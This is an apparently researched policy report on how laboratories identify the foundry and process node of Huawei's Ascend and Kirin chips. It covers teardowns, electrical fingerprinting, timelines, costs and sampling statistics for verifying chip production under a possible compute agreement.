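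The photographs contained little evidence that SMIC had made the chip. Die area per core had risen from about 14 mm² to 27 mm², an increase of almost 90%. N+1 is only about 17% less dense than N6, so a change of process could explain only a small part of the increase. Huawei must have changed the design, whoever manufactured it. The attribution depended on the belief that TSMC could not have made the chip, because the law forbade it.

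TechInsights then bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor layer by layer. It identified the die as TSMC's. heise online's *Surprise* set out three possible explanations: Huawei was using stock from before the ban, TSMC was still making chips for Huawei directly or through a third party, or SMIC could copy TSMC's technology more exactly than anyone had thought. The third would have meant that the identification was wrong.

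TSMC's response made that very unlikely. TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing its report, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department (Freifeld, *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei device after TechInsights finding*, 2024). A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC had discovered the diversion on 11 October 2024 and stopped shipments to the customer concerned (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). The dies had apparently come through an intermediary, because the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered matching chips from TSMC, although it denied any business with Huawei (Prothom Alo, *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*).

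This is the best independent confirmation available. TSMC keeps the design data for the chips it makes, so it could compare the die with its own orders, which no outside laboratory can do. It began looking only because TechInsights had alerted it, but its records do not depend on TechInsights' measurements. It also had reason to deny a match. In *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, Cao (2025) relays a Reuters report that the resulting US investigation could cost the company $1 billion or more. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC wrote only that a customer's chip "might have been diverted" to an unnamed restricted entity. Huawei maintained that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions and denied having launched the 910B.

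A year later the same question arose for the Ascend 910C, which contains two computing dies. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had completed its first analyses, and on 3 October it said publicly that TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples. TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology" (quoted in Notebookcheck, *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*). The reply goes further than the annual report, because TSMC no longer disputes that the die is its own. TSMC added that it had halted production and sales of the chip. A teardown can show that two dies have the same design, but the claim that TSMC made no more of them after October 2024 depends on TSMC's records.

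Most of the laboratory evidence behind these public conclusions is private. TechInsights sells its die and package analyses of the 910B to subscribers and released the first 910C analyses the same way. Even the original finding became public through unnamed people who described a private report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). An outsider can examine Kurnalsalts' photographs and TSMC's statements but cannot see which features led TechInsights to identify TSMC as the foundry. TSMC's response largely makes up for this missing evidence. If a laboratory attributed a die to SMIC, the equivalent check would require SMIC to open its order records to inspectors.

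### Whether SMIC copied TSMC

heise online's third explanation grew out of an older dispute. When TechInsights found N+1 in 2022, it said that "initial images suggest it is a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology", as *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* quotes it. Others repeated the claim with less caution. In its 2024 article on the Ascend chip, heise online stated as fact that SMIC had copied TSMC's earlier 7nm technology. If the copy were close enough, an inspector could not tell the two foundries apart.

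Jones disputed this after seeing the measurements, pointing to N+1's 10nm-like pitches and single diffusion break, neither of which matches TSMC's first 7nm process. Jones thought SMIC might have adopted elements of TSMC's process, but saw too many differences for N+1 to be a copy. According to Clarke, TechInsights' follow-up comparison listed many similarities to TSMC's 7nm process, along with larger dimensions in N+1.

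The two positions are partly about different things. SMIC could have learned how TSMC builds a fin or a contact and still have printed everything at larger pitches, and structures can look alike in images at any pitch. The speed of SMIC's progress doesn't settle whether it copied TSMC either. TechInsights estimated that SMIC took two years to get from 14nm to 7nm, while TSMC took three years from 16nm and Samsung took five from 14nm. Copying would explain SMIC's speed, but so would following an approach that others had already shown to work. Abt also notes that SMIC had been working on 7nm for a long time.

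The remaining differences between SMIC's and TSMC's processes matter more for identification than where SMIC's knowledge came from. A laboratory should not confuse SMIC's N+2 with TSMC's N6, since their gate and M1 pitches both differ clearly. N+3 and N7+ are harder to tell apart because both have single diffusion breaks and a 3:2 ratio of M1 wires to gates. If N7+ kept N7's 57 nm gate pitch, its M1 pitch would be 38 nm, the same as N+3's. The laboratory would then have to rely on other features, such as the cell height, the M0 pitch and the four groups of M0 wire widths that SMIC's quadruple patterning produces.

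### One process at two foundries

A licensed process could match the original more closely than a copied one. Ahmad and Wagner report, without naming a source, that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. The licensee would be HLMC, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking arm.

Other reports support part of the claim. In March 2026, Reuters cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that this business, also known as Huali, was preparing a 7nm process at its Shanghai plant (Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* adds that research began in 2025 and that Huawei and SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked equipment maker, were helping. Both reports describe Hua Hong as developing the technology, and neither mentions a licence. heise online's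 *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process and forecasts output of only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

As of early December 2026, neither SMIC nor Hua Hong appears to have confirmed that SMIC licensed its process to Hua Hong, and no laboratory appears to have published measurements of a 7nm chip from Hua Hong. A teardown could test the report of a licence. The Chinese AI chip designer Biren reportedly plans to use Hua Hong's new production line. If a Biren chip known to come from that line had the same gate pitch, M1 pitch and cell height as SMIC's N+2 process, a licence or some other transfer from SMIC would be much more likely.

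If the report is correct, the dimensions that identify N+2 today will no longer show that SMIC made the chip. A licensee would probably also take over the cell libraries, because customers could then move their designs across with little work. Edge structures might still differ, and so might the shape of the fins if the two factories use different equipment. Telling the two foundries apart would be unnecessary for a limit on China's total production, since both are Chinese, but it would matter if the agreement set separate limits for each factory or if inspectors had access to SMIC's plants and not to Hua Hong's.

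### Electrical tests of a chip's origin

Researchers have also tried to identify a chip's factory from the chip's electrical behaviour, without opening it. Two factories that follow the same recipe still produce transistors and wires with slightly different properties. Chips from the same factory also differ, so one measurement on one chip is little evidence of where it was made, but the distribution of many measurements can be characteristic of the factory.

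Wendt, Koushanfar and Potkonjak (2014), in *Techniques for foundry identification*, proposed comparing two properties of a chip's transistors: the length of the channel and the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. An algorithm infers both for many transistors on the chip. A statistical test then compares the results with those from a known foundry. One of their tests, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

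D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of transistors on the suspect chip with a value of x or less, and F₂(x) is the same share for transistors from the known foundry. If D is larger than chance would normally produce, the two sets of transistors probably come from different distributions.

*Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution* tests a related idea on purpose-built chips. Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, designed each chip with 512 small test circuits: resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that switch back and forth at a speed set by the transistors and wires. One factory made a batch of 80 chips, one of them defective, and a second factory made two batches of 40. The researchers trained a machine-learning classifier on some of the chips and tested it on the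 rest, rotating the groups until it had classified every chip.

The classifier assigned 157 of the 159 chips (98.7%) to the right factory. Combining different kinds of circuit was important. The best single kind, a type of capacitor, gave an average error of 3.8%, while the resistance of the second wiring layer gave 45.6%, hardly better than guessing. The full set of measurements took about 13 minutes per chip. The ring oscillators would take up less than 1% of a 7 by 7 mm die, so a designer could add them to a real product cheaply.

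The classifier may have achieved this accuracy by learning to recognise a batch rather than a factory, because all the chips from the first factory came from a single batch. It could also separate the second factory's two batches from each other with 98.8% accuracy. Ruling out this explanation would take many batches from each factory, and Helinski and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be due to chance. They also point out that choosing between two known factories is easier than naming the factory behind an unknown chip.

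*A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (Ahmadi, Bidmeshki et al., 2016) addresses the narrower question of whether a particular product came from an approved factory. Its test is specific to one chip design, because each factory's peculiarities affect each design differently. The paper demonstrates the test on two large industrial datasets for a 65nm radio chip that Texas Instruments made in two factories. The situation at SMIC and Hua Hong may be similar, since the same design could come from two plants. But the test requires measurements from chips known to have come from the approved factory, and an inspector would have to get these from the party under inspection.

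Other methods use properties that every chip already has. Ohio State University describes a method that measures the capacitance and leakage of a chip's power and signal wiring. The distributions of these values depend on the foundry's process, and the same measurements could also identify individual dies. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) identifies a memory chip's manufacturer from small variations in its response times. This could help identify who made the memory in an AI package, but not who made the computing die.

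Electrical tests leave the chip working, so an inspector could test many chips and tear down only those with unusual results. At the error rate in the Sandia experiment, about 13 in every 1,000 chips would get the wrong label, so one odd result would justify a teardown but not prove a violation. The accuracy also might not carry over to AI chips, since Sandia's chips were made on a 350nm process that dates from 1995. Helinski and colleagues expect newer processes to vary more, which would make factories easier to tell apart, but fewer companies now supply the manufacturing equipment, which could make factories more alike.

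## How long identification takes

TechInsights says it identified the process of Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone chip within about a day. Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip had been out for roughly two years before anyone reported publicly that a laboratory had traced it to TSMC. The physical work on the two chips was much the same, so most of the difference in time must come from outside the laboratory. The total time covers getting a sample after the chip first ships, reaching a first verdict on the node, and producing a full report on the process.

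### The public record

Laboratories rarely disclose when they received a sample, so outsiders can usually date only the chip's first sale and the first public identification of its node. The time between those dates includes any period when the laboratory kept its result private.

| Chip | First sale or shipment | First public verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa | July 2021 (uncertain) | July 2022 | About 12 months |
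| Ascend 910B | 2022 (month uncertain) | 22 October 2024 | About 2 years |
| Kirin 9000s | 29 August 2023 (uncertain) | Early September 2023 | About a week |
| Kirin 9020 | 26 November 2024 (in a shop) | 12 December 2024 | 16 days |
| Kirin X90 | May 2025 (day uncertain) | 23 June 2025 | 3–8 weeks |
| Ascend 910C | About May 2025 (uncertain) | 3 October 2025 | About 5 months |
| Kirin 9030 | November 2025 (day uncertain) | 11 December 2025 | 11–40 days |
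| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 (planned date) | None found | At least 8 months, if on schedule |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 7 September 2026 | None based on published pitches | Almost 13 weeks so far |

The open delays run to early December 2026. Some of the starting dates are uncertain. For the Kirin 9000s, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* gives the phone's launch as 3 September 2023, but TechInsights elsewhere dates its own discovery of the process to August. Both dates can be right only if the laboratory had the phone before the launch. According to press reports at the time, Huawei began selling the phone on 29 August without an announcement, so the laboratory would have had it for about a week at most before 3 September. The date for the Ascend 910C comes from press reports about when Huawei planned to begin mass shipments, and some customers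 may have had the chip earlier.

The MinerVa's process node took a year to identify, even though the MinerVa was not a restricted product. Laboratories probably had no reason to buy one sooner, because nobody was looking for an advanced SMIC process in a Bitcoin miner.

### Phone chips

Huawei's phones attract attention at launch, and laboratories can buy them in shops. Sixteen days after shoppers were photographed trying the Mate 70 in Beijing, Savov and Wu (2024) reported TechInsights' conclusion about its Kirin 9020 chip in *Huawei’s new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling*. The laboratory work probably took much less time. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* says the phone had "just landed" in the laboratory, yet already names the process as N+2. The Kirin 9010 of 2024 was a similar case, though the exact dates are uncertain. Sohail, in *Huawei’s Pura 70 Ultra Teardown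 Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*, relays TechInsights' finding that the chip used the same SMIC process as its predecessor.

The Kirin X90 took longer, although TechInsights already knew its process. A few weeks may have passed between the laptop's launch and the first deliveries.

The best-dated example is the Kirin 9030, which Huawei launched in November 2025, according to Parameter. TechInsights published its verdict on 11 December, based on an "exploratory teardown", and a full process report 92 days later, on 13 March 2026. Ahmad and Wagner's report for SemiAnalysis came out on 14 June, 185 days after the first verdict. Their laboratory was new, this was its first public report, and it was also doing paid work for clients, so the interval does not mean it needed six months for one chip.

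The Kirin 9050 Pro shows that a phone launch does not guarantee a quick measurement. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) covered the launch on 7 September. According to IT之家, the analysis firm Kurnal Insights published die photographs on 30 September, 23 days later, and Bùi described a laboratory cross-section on 3 October. But by early December no laboratory appears to have published the pitches of either die. The stacked design needs twice as many slices, which would add days rather than months. TechInsights may have measured the chip and sold the results privately, or China's restrictions on the company may have slowed it down, but the public record doesn't show which.

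### AI accelerators

Events moved quickly once TechInsights had its findings on the Ascend 910B. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* dates those findings to 9 October 2024, 13 days before the news became public. It also says that TSMC learned of them on 23 October, which is almost certainly too late. A Taiwanese official said TSMC itself discovered the diversion on 11 October, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that US officials met TSMC executives in mid-October to discuss the company's supply chain.

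Even if TechInsights had spent three months on the chip, well over a year of the delay would remain. The difficulty of getting an accelerator probably explains much of it, but low demand may also have contributed, because a commercial laboratory examines what its customers will pay for. Most observers believed that SMIC had made the 910B, so there was less reason to check. Nobody was waiting to learn who made the original Ascend 910 either, and TechInsights published a floorplan analysis of it only in July 2024, about five years after Huawei launched it.

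Identification was faster for the Ascend 910C, perhaps because the 910B had shown that the question was worth investigating. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights announced both that it had received the chip and that it had completed its first analyses. It released the analyses to subscribers immediately, but did not say publicly that TSMC had made the dies until 39 days later. If mass shipments began in May, TechInsights obtained the sample and completed the initial work in less than four months. An inspector with a right to samples could have avoided most of the wait for the chip and all of the wait for publication.

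No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950, Huawei's next-generation chip. Huawei had planned to release the first version, the 950PR, in early 2026, and the research group Epoch AI lists a second version, the 950DT, for the fourth quarter. Both use the same computing die. Epoch AI expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC than the 910C did, but a similar expectation about the 910B proved wrong.

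SemiAnalysis has had access to a working 950PR. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, measured how long each processor core took to read from different memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, matching the chip's two computing dies. Timing tests like this can count dies without opening the package, but they do not show gate pitch. They also require only permission to run programs on a chip, while a teardown requires a chip that its owner is willing to have destroyed.

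### Laboratory time for a minimum identification

TechInsights sells a "Process Node Assessment" that is close to the minimum needed to name a node. According to the company, its assessment of a Qualcomm antenna switch, a much simpler chip than a processor, contains photographs and X-rays of the package, die photographs, SEM cross-sections with measurements, TEM images of the transistors and an analysis of the materials. For a 7nm-class logic chip, the essential parts would be a die photograph, a fin-cut, a gate-cut and a comparison with the reference library.

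The hours below are rough estimates for one die, assuming that the instruments are free and that both slices land in ordinary logic.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| X-ray and photograph the package | 2–4 hours |
| Remove the package and photograph the die | 3–8 hours |
| Find suitable logic and cut two slices | 6–12 hours |
| Calibrate the microscope and image both slices | 4–8 hours |
| Measure, calculate density and search the library | 4–8 hours |
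| Total | 19–40 hours |

Identification takes between about a day of continuous work and one person's working week. If a slice misses the logic, the laboratory would have to cut and image another, which would add roughly 5 to 10 hours.

The Kirin 9000s teardown suggests that the lower end is realistic. When TechInsights announced its finding, it said it had analysed the phone "in the last 24 hours", apparently including all the pitch measurements. But the company was advertising its speed and did not specify when the 24 hours began. It also gave the chip priority over other work, which it could not do for every sample in a large inspection programme.

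### Full process reports and layer-by-layer reconstruction

A full process report contains more detail than is normally needed to check a chip against a cap. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* includes a spreadsheet of the hundreds of manufacturing steps that SMIC would have needed to make the chip. TechInsights also measured the electrical behaviour of individual transistors in one of the processor cores. Competitors and equipment makers want this information, but it isn't needed to identify the node. When TechInsights later reconstructed the process flow of the Kirin 9030 Pro, it explained that its earlier work had established which process SMIC used and that the new analysis examined how SMIC had implemented it.

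Copying a circuit requires imaging every layer across the whole die, which is far slower. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) to speed this up. It aimed to image all the layers of a 10nm-generation chip across one square centimetre in less than 25 days.

Imaging one square centimetre in 25 days is a rate of 4 mm² per day. At that rate, the Kirin 9030's die of about 140 mm² would take 35 days. The 910B's computing die, at 665.61 mm², would take 166 days, and the two dies of that size in a 910C would take 333 days if the laboratory imaged them one after the other. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950's two computing dies at about 400 mm² each, so the pair would take 200 days. Die size barely affects a minimum identification, which needs only a slice through a few rows of cells, and that slice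 is equally small on any die.

These times assume that a laboratory could meet the target. One group working under RAVEN, at the US measurement institute NIST, built an X-ray instrument small enough for an ordinary laboratory and showed that it could image 160 nm features in six layers of a chip. That is about five times the spacing of the closest wires on N+3. After imaging, software and analysts still have to turn the pictures into a circuit. Inspectors might want the circuit if they suspected hidden functions, but a node-adjusted cap wouldn't justify spending a year to get it.

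### Processes missing from the reference library

When a chip's measurements match nothing in the library, the laboratory cannot be sure whether it has found a new process or has cut the chip in an unusual place, so it needs to cut and measure more slices.

Ahmad and Wagner's work on N+3 used at least seven slices, compared with two for a minimum identification. Their published images include fin-cuts through three kinds of processor core and a block of memory in the Kirin 9030, a gate-cut through one of the cores, and a fin-cut and gate-cut of the Helio G99. At 5 to 10 hours per slice, cutting and imaging alone would take 35 to 70 hours instead of 10 to 20. Some of the additional cuts helped resolve open questions, such as how SMIC had patterned the fins.

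A missing reference can also leave the name of the process less certain. The research firm Yole Group confirmed in its own study of the Kirin 9000s that Huawei had changed the manufacturing process since the Kirin 9000, but it only "assumed" that the new one was SMIC's N+2. A laboratory can establish that two chips differ by comparing them, but to name the process it needs a sample of known origin or somebody else's identification.

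In the dated cases, first verdicts on new processes did not clearly take longer than the verdict on a familiar one. TechInsights identified N+2 within days when it was new and N+3 in at most 40 days, while the Kirin X90, made on the by then familiar N+2, took between three and eight weeks. Three cases are too few to rule out a delay for new processes, especially since these times include shipping and publication. TechInsights had also already measured the previous SMIC generation before each new process, which gave it an advantage. It would probably take longer to identify a process from a foundry whose earlier advanced chips it had not measured.

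### Cost and yearly capacity

Neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis advertises a price for identifying one chip, and both invite buyers to contact their sales teams. A minimum identification needs 10 to 20 hours of cutting and electron microscopy. Renting the instruments at $300 an hour would cost $3,000 to $6,000, which is a rough lower limit on the total cost. Skilled staff, sample preparation and access to a reference library would add to that. The destroyed accelerator could easily cost more than the instrument time.

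A team working one shift has about 2,000 hours a year. If it handles one die at a time and each takes 19 to 40 hours, it can identify roughly 50 to 105 dies a year. A 910C has two computing dies, so the team could test 25 to 52 of these packages a year if it examined both dies in each. It could do more by preparing one sample while another was in the microscope, or by running the instruments at night. Testing 1,000 dies a year would take about 10 to 20 such teams, which would be a large but feasible laboratory.

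Existing commercial capacity might not be available at short notice. SemiAnalysis concentrates on data-centre chips for its major clients, and says TechInsights has invested too little in equipment because its private-equity owners are selling it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* notes that nobody has officially confirmed the sale. SemiAnalysis took about 18 months to build its laboratory. Governments that wanted their own would therefore have to start well before an agreement took effect, and spend part of that time measuring chips of known origin to fill the laboratory's library.

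## Judging a whole production run from a few chips

A cap would cover every die in a production run, but a laboratory can cut open only a few. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025, while one laboratory team could examine perhaps a hundred dies in a year. How much the laboratory can infer about the rest of the run from this sample depends on how many chips it tests, who chose them, and whether the product name covers one kind of die or several.

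### One name for different dies

A designer can have two foundries make the same product, as Apple did in 2015 when Samsung and TSMC both made its A9 phone processor. Buyers could not choose which version they got, but Chipworks could tell the two apart by die size, about 96 mm² for Samsung's and 104.5 mm² for TSMC's. A designer who moves a chip to another foundry usually has to lay it out again with that foundry's standard cells, so the two versions rarely have exactly the same area.

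Huawei may also have used two foundries for its Ascend 910C. TrendForce's *Huawei's Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China's AI Race Heats Up* (2025) relays a report that the chip uses 7nm dies from both TSMC and SMIC, with TSMC making most of them. The mix can also change over time. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough memory to build about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. If both are right, many of the 910Cs built later that year may contain SMIC dies, and tearing down one bought in 2025 would not reliably show how they were made.

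More detailed model names don't solve the problem. Huawei has sold the 910B as the 910B1, 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4, and Shan and Patel describe many variants of the Ascend 950 with different core counts, cache sizes and memory. They attribute most of this variety to binning, in which a manufacturer sorts dies by quality and sells the weaker ones as lesser models. As a result, two dies from the same wafer can be sold as different models, and a single model can include dies from two foundries.

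### The number of samples

Suppose that a share p of the chips in a production run differs from what the manufacturer declared. A chip drawn at random matches the declaration with probability 1 − p, and n such chips all match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one that differs is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share that differs from the declaration | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
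|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the share p of undeclared chips is small, the number of samples needed is about 3 divided by p. This number hardly depends on the size of the run, so 299 samples give nearly the same assurance about 30,000 chips as about 3 million. But 1% of 30,000 is 300 chips, while 1% of 3 million is 30,000, so an inspector who wants to detect a fixed number of undeclared chips needs more samples as production grows. At 19 to 40 hours per die, fully identifying 299 dies would take one team three to six years.

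A party gains little by spreading a violation over a longer period. If 10% of one year's chips violate the declaration, inspectors who sample 29 chips have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. If the party spreads the same number of violating chips over ten years of equal production, the share falls to 1%, but inspectors who sample 29 chips a year take 290 samples in total and still have about a 95% chance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) reaches a similar result for inspectors who sample chips for signs of a large AI training run. Using fewer chips for up to 100 times as long reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. However, spreading out the violation may delay its detection by years.

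The formula also gives the largest share of the production run that could violate the declaration when all n samples match it. At 95% confidence, this limit is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% for five samples, 14% for 20, and 5% for 59.

All of these figures assume random sampling, meaning that every chip in the run has the same chance of selection and that one draw does not affect the next. Chips in the same server probably come from the same batch, so an inspector may learn little more from five of them than from one. The two computing dies in a 910C may also be related. If Huawei always pairs dies from the same foundry, the ten dies in five packages count as only five draws, and the limit after a clean result stays at 45%. If it pairs dies at random, they count as ten draws and the limit falls to 26%.

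Buying chips on the open market violates the assumption more seriously, because the laboratory can get only what somebody is willing to sell. These chips may be older than average, come from only a few customers, or belong to the lower grades. If a manufacturer put one foundry's dies into chips for commercial customers and another's into chips for the state, a laboratory that bought only from commercial customers would never find the second foundry's dies. Buying more chips from the same sellers would not correct this.

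### What the Ascend samples can show

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) states that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that "every single one used TSMC dies". It does not say how many chips this covers or how the buyers got them. Bloomberg Government's later report on TechInsights' 910C teardowns concluded only that "at least some" of the processors contained TSMC's components.

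Even if five randomly chosen chips all had TSMC dies, 45% of the chips could still have dies from elsewhere. The statement therefore cannot establish that TSMC made all of them. Patel and colleagues attribute only the "vast majority" to TSMC and note that SMIC can make the chip too.

Five samples that all came from TSMC would be stronger evidence against the opposite view, that SMIC made most of the chips. SemiAnalysis itself had held that view a few months earlier, writing in its autumn 2024 report *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei relied primarily on SMIC for the 910B and that the volume from TSMC was relatively low. If SMIC had made half the chips, five random samples would all have come from TSMC only about 3% of the time. But the real samples were not random, and a buyer may have been more likely to find the TSMC version.

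Published estimates of SMIC's output do not show what share of Huawei's Ascend chips used dies from SMIC rather than TSMC. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If about 50,000 of the 2024 chips were also 910Cs, as Epoch AI estimates, the two years' shipments contained about 2 million computing dies. Patel and colleagues say Huawei had received more than 2.9 million from TSMC, which would have been enough for every chip. They also expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That would have been more than enough for that year's shipments.

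Huawei did not have enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the computing dies, to turn all of both foundries' dies into finished chips. SMIC's share of the dies in these shipments could therefore have been anywhere from zero to about 70%, if its forecast output is right. The top of that range is unlikely, because SMIC increased production gradually and many of its dies would have come too late for the year's chips. Huawei's reported projections for 2025 and 2026 don't narrow the range either, because they include dies already in stock, according to IEEE ComSoc.

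The lower limit depends on how many dies TSMC made. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, which heard from government officials that TSMC made more than 2 million. If TSMC made close to 2 million and Huawei lost a fifth of its dies in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies to build these chips, so at least a fifth would have come from somewhere other than TSMC.

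The US government's estimate for 2025 was much lower. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year. Epoch AI suggests this figure may count only chips made entirely within China. If so, and if total shipments were 805,000, SMIC's share for the year would be about 25%. Five randomly chosen chips would then include none made by SMIC 24% of the time, and an inspector would need to sample 11 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

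The samples also predate most of the output in question. 3DTested cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that SMIC began increasing its production of Ascend dies in the third quarter of 2024. Chips that laboratories had acquired by April 2025 could not include dies that SMIC made later that year, so even a random sample would have represented only the chips that existed at the time.

### Screening many chips against a few reference chips

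A laboratory could avoid measuring every sampled chip in full by completely analysing a few reference chips, then using cheaper tests to check whether many others match them. It would tear down any chip that did not match, as well as some that did.

| Screen | Effect on the chip | What it compares with the reference | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die photograph | Destroys it | Die area, marking and the layout of large blocks | The same layout made by another factory |
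| Infrared imaging | Leaves it working | The layout of large blocks | Pitches, and any die behind the nearest one |
| X-ray | Leaves it working | The number, size and position of dies | A different process in a die of the same size |
| Electrical tests | Leaves it working | Working cores, speed, timing and power use | Differences smaller than the normal variation between chips |

A die photograph takes only a few hours. It should distinguish a TSMC version of an Ascend die from a SMIC N+2 version, because the two processes have different gate pitches and the designer would have had to lay out the chip again. It probably would not distinguish SMIC dies from Hua Hong dies if both companies made the same layout on a shared process.

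An inspector can use infrared light to photograph the layout without destroying the chip. Silicon is transparent to short-wave infrared, so the light can enter through the back of the die, reflect off the lowest metal layers and return to a camera. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) demonstrates this with a lightly modified digital camera on chips still mounted in finished products. It applies the method to small packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed. On an AI accelerator, the inspector would first have to remove the cooler and any lid, and somebody would need to show that the method works on such a large die.

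Infrared images have a resolution of about a micrometre, which is wider than 17 gate pitches on N+3, so they show memory blocks and processor cores but not individual cells. They also show only the die nearest the camera, which is a problem for stacked chips such as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Downing (2026) reports in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that a teardown found mostly cache and input/output circuits in the lower of that chip's two dies. An infrared image of the lower die would show almost nothing of the main processor. Stacking is not yet a concern for the Ascend line, which Epoch AI does not expect to use stacked logic until 2030.

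X-rays can quickly reveal a substituted product if the dies differ in size, as those of the 910C and the Ascend 950 do, but they cannot show whether TSMC or SMIC made a die of a given size.

Electrical tests can check some of a chip's properties without relying on its label. Shan and Patel ran more and more copies of a memory-reading program at once on an Ascend 950PR. Each read took 182 nanoseconds with 56 copies and 391 with 64. They interpret the jump as a sign that the chip had 56 cores of one type and the extra copies had to wait for a free one. But because of binning, two dies from the same wafer can have different numbers of working cores, so a difference in core count between chips would often be a false alarm. The owner may also control the chip's internal software and could change how the chip behaves under test, so an inspector should measure power use with separate equipment.

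An imperfect screen requires more samples. If it catches a non-matching chip with probability d, each sample exposes a violation with probability p × d, and the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

At p = 1%, a screen that catches half the non-matching chips needs 598 samples, compared with 299 for one that catches them all. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) applies the same rule to inspectors looking for hidden AI computing. The number of site visits they need grows roughly as 1/d, where d is the chance that they find the computing when they visit a site that has it. The rule fails if all the hidden computing is at one site. With d = 0.5, the inspectors then need 4.6 times as many visits instead of twice as many, because they may visit the right site, miss the computing and have to go through the whole list again. Something similar could happen if a party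 kept all its undeclared chips in one data centre.

Screening can still greatly reduce the number of teardowns. Suppose 1% of chips violate the declaration and an electrical test mislabels 1.3% of chips in either direction, the error rate in the Sandia experiment with two known factories. Out of 1,000 chips, the test would flag about 10 that violate the declaration and 13 that do not. Tearing down those 23 chips would almost certainly expose a violation. Without screening, it would take 299 teardowns of randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding one. This calculation assumes the test works as well on AI chips, which nobody has shown.

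It also assumes that the screen can detect the kind of violation that occurred. If two processes give the same result, d is zero and screening more chips will not help. The laboratory should therefore also tear down some chips that passed. If 59 randomly chosen ones all match the manufacturer's declaration, the inspector can be 95% confident that violations make up no more than 5% of the chips that passed.

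### Deliberate deception

It is easy to expose a false marking about a chip's process, because relabelling the package doesn't change the die's area or pitches. If a chip from a 7nm-class process were labelled as 16nm, a fin-cut and a gate-cut would reveal it. They would not reveal a false manufacturing date, because new dies have the same dimensions as older ones from the same factory and process. If an agreement exempted chips made before it took effect, a party could therefore pass off new chips as old stock. For the same reason, a teardown could not date the Ascend 910C's dies.

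When a party hands over only chips that match its declaration, measuring them more carefully does not help, because the measurements are already correct. The inspectors would need the right to choose the samples. They could also run electrical tests on chips already installed in data centres and compare the results with those from the samples. If the samples all came from one good batch, they would probably vary less than the installed chips. The comparison would miss the deception if the hidden chips behaved like the samples, or if the inspectors had no access to the data centres that held them.

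Inspectors who sample from a list of declared chips will never draw an undeclared one, however many exist. A company may deny even a widely used product, as Huawei did with the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* puts that chip's 2024 sales at over half a million. Purchases on the open market help because a single specimen, even one not chosen at random, is enough to prove that an undeclared product exists. A teardown would then establish the chip's node, but not how many others were made.

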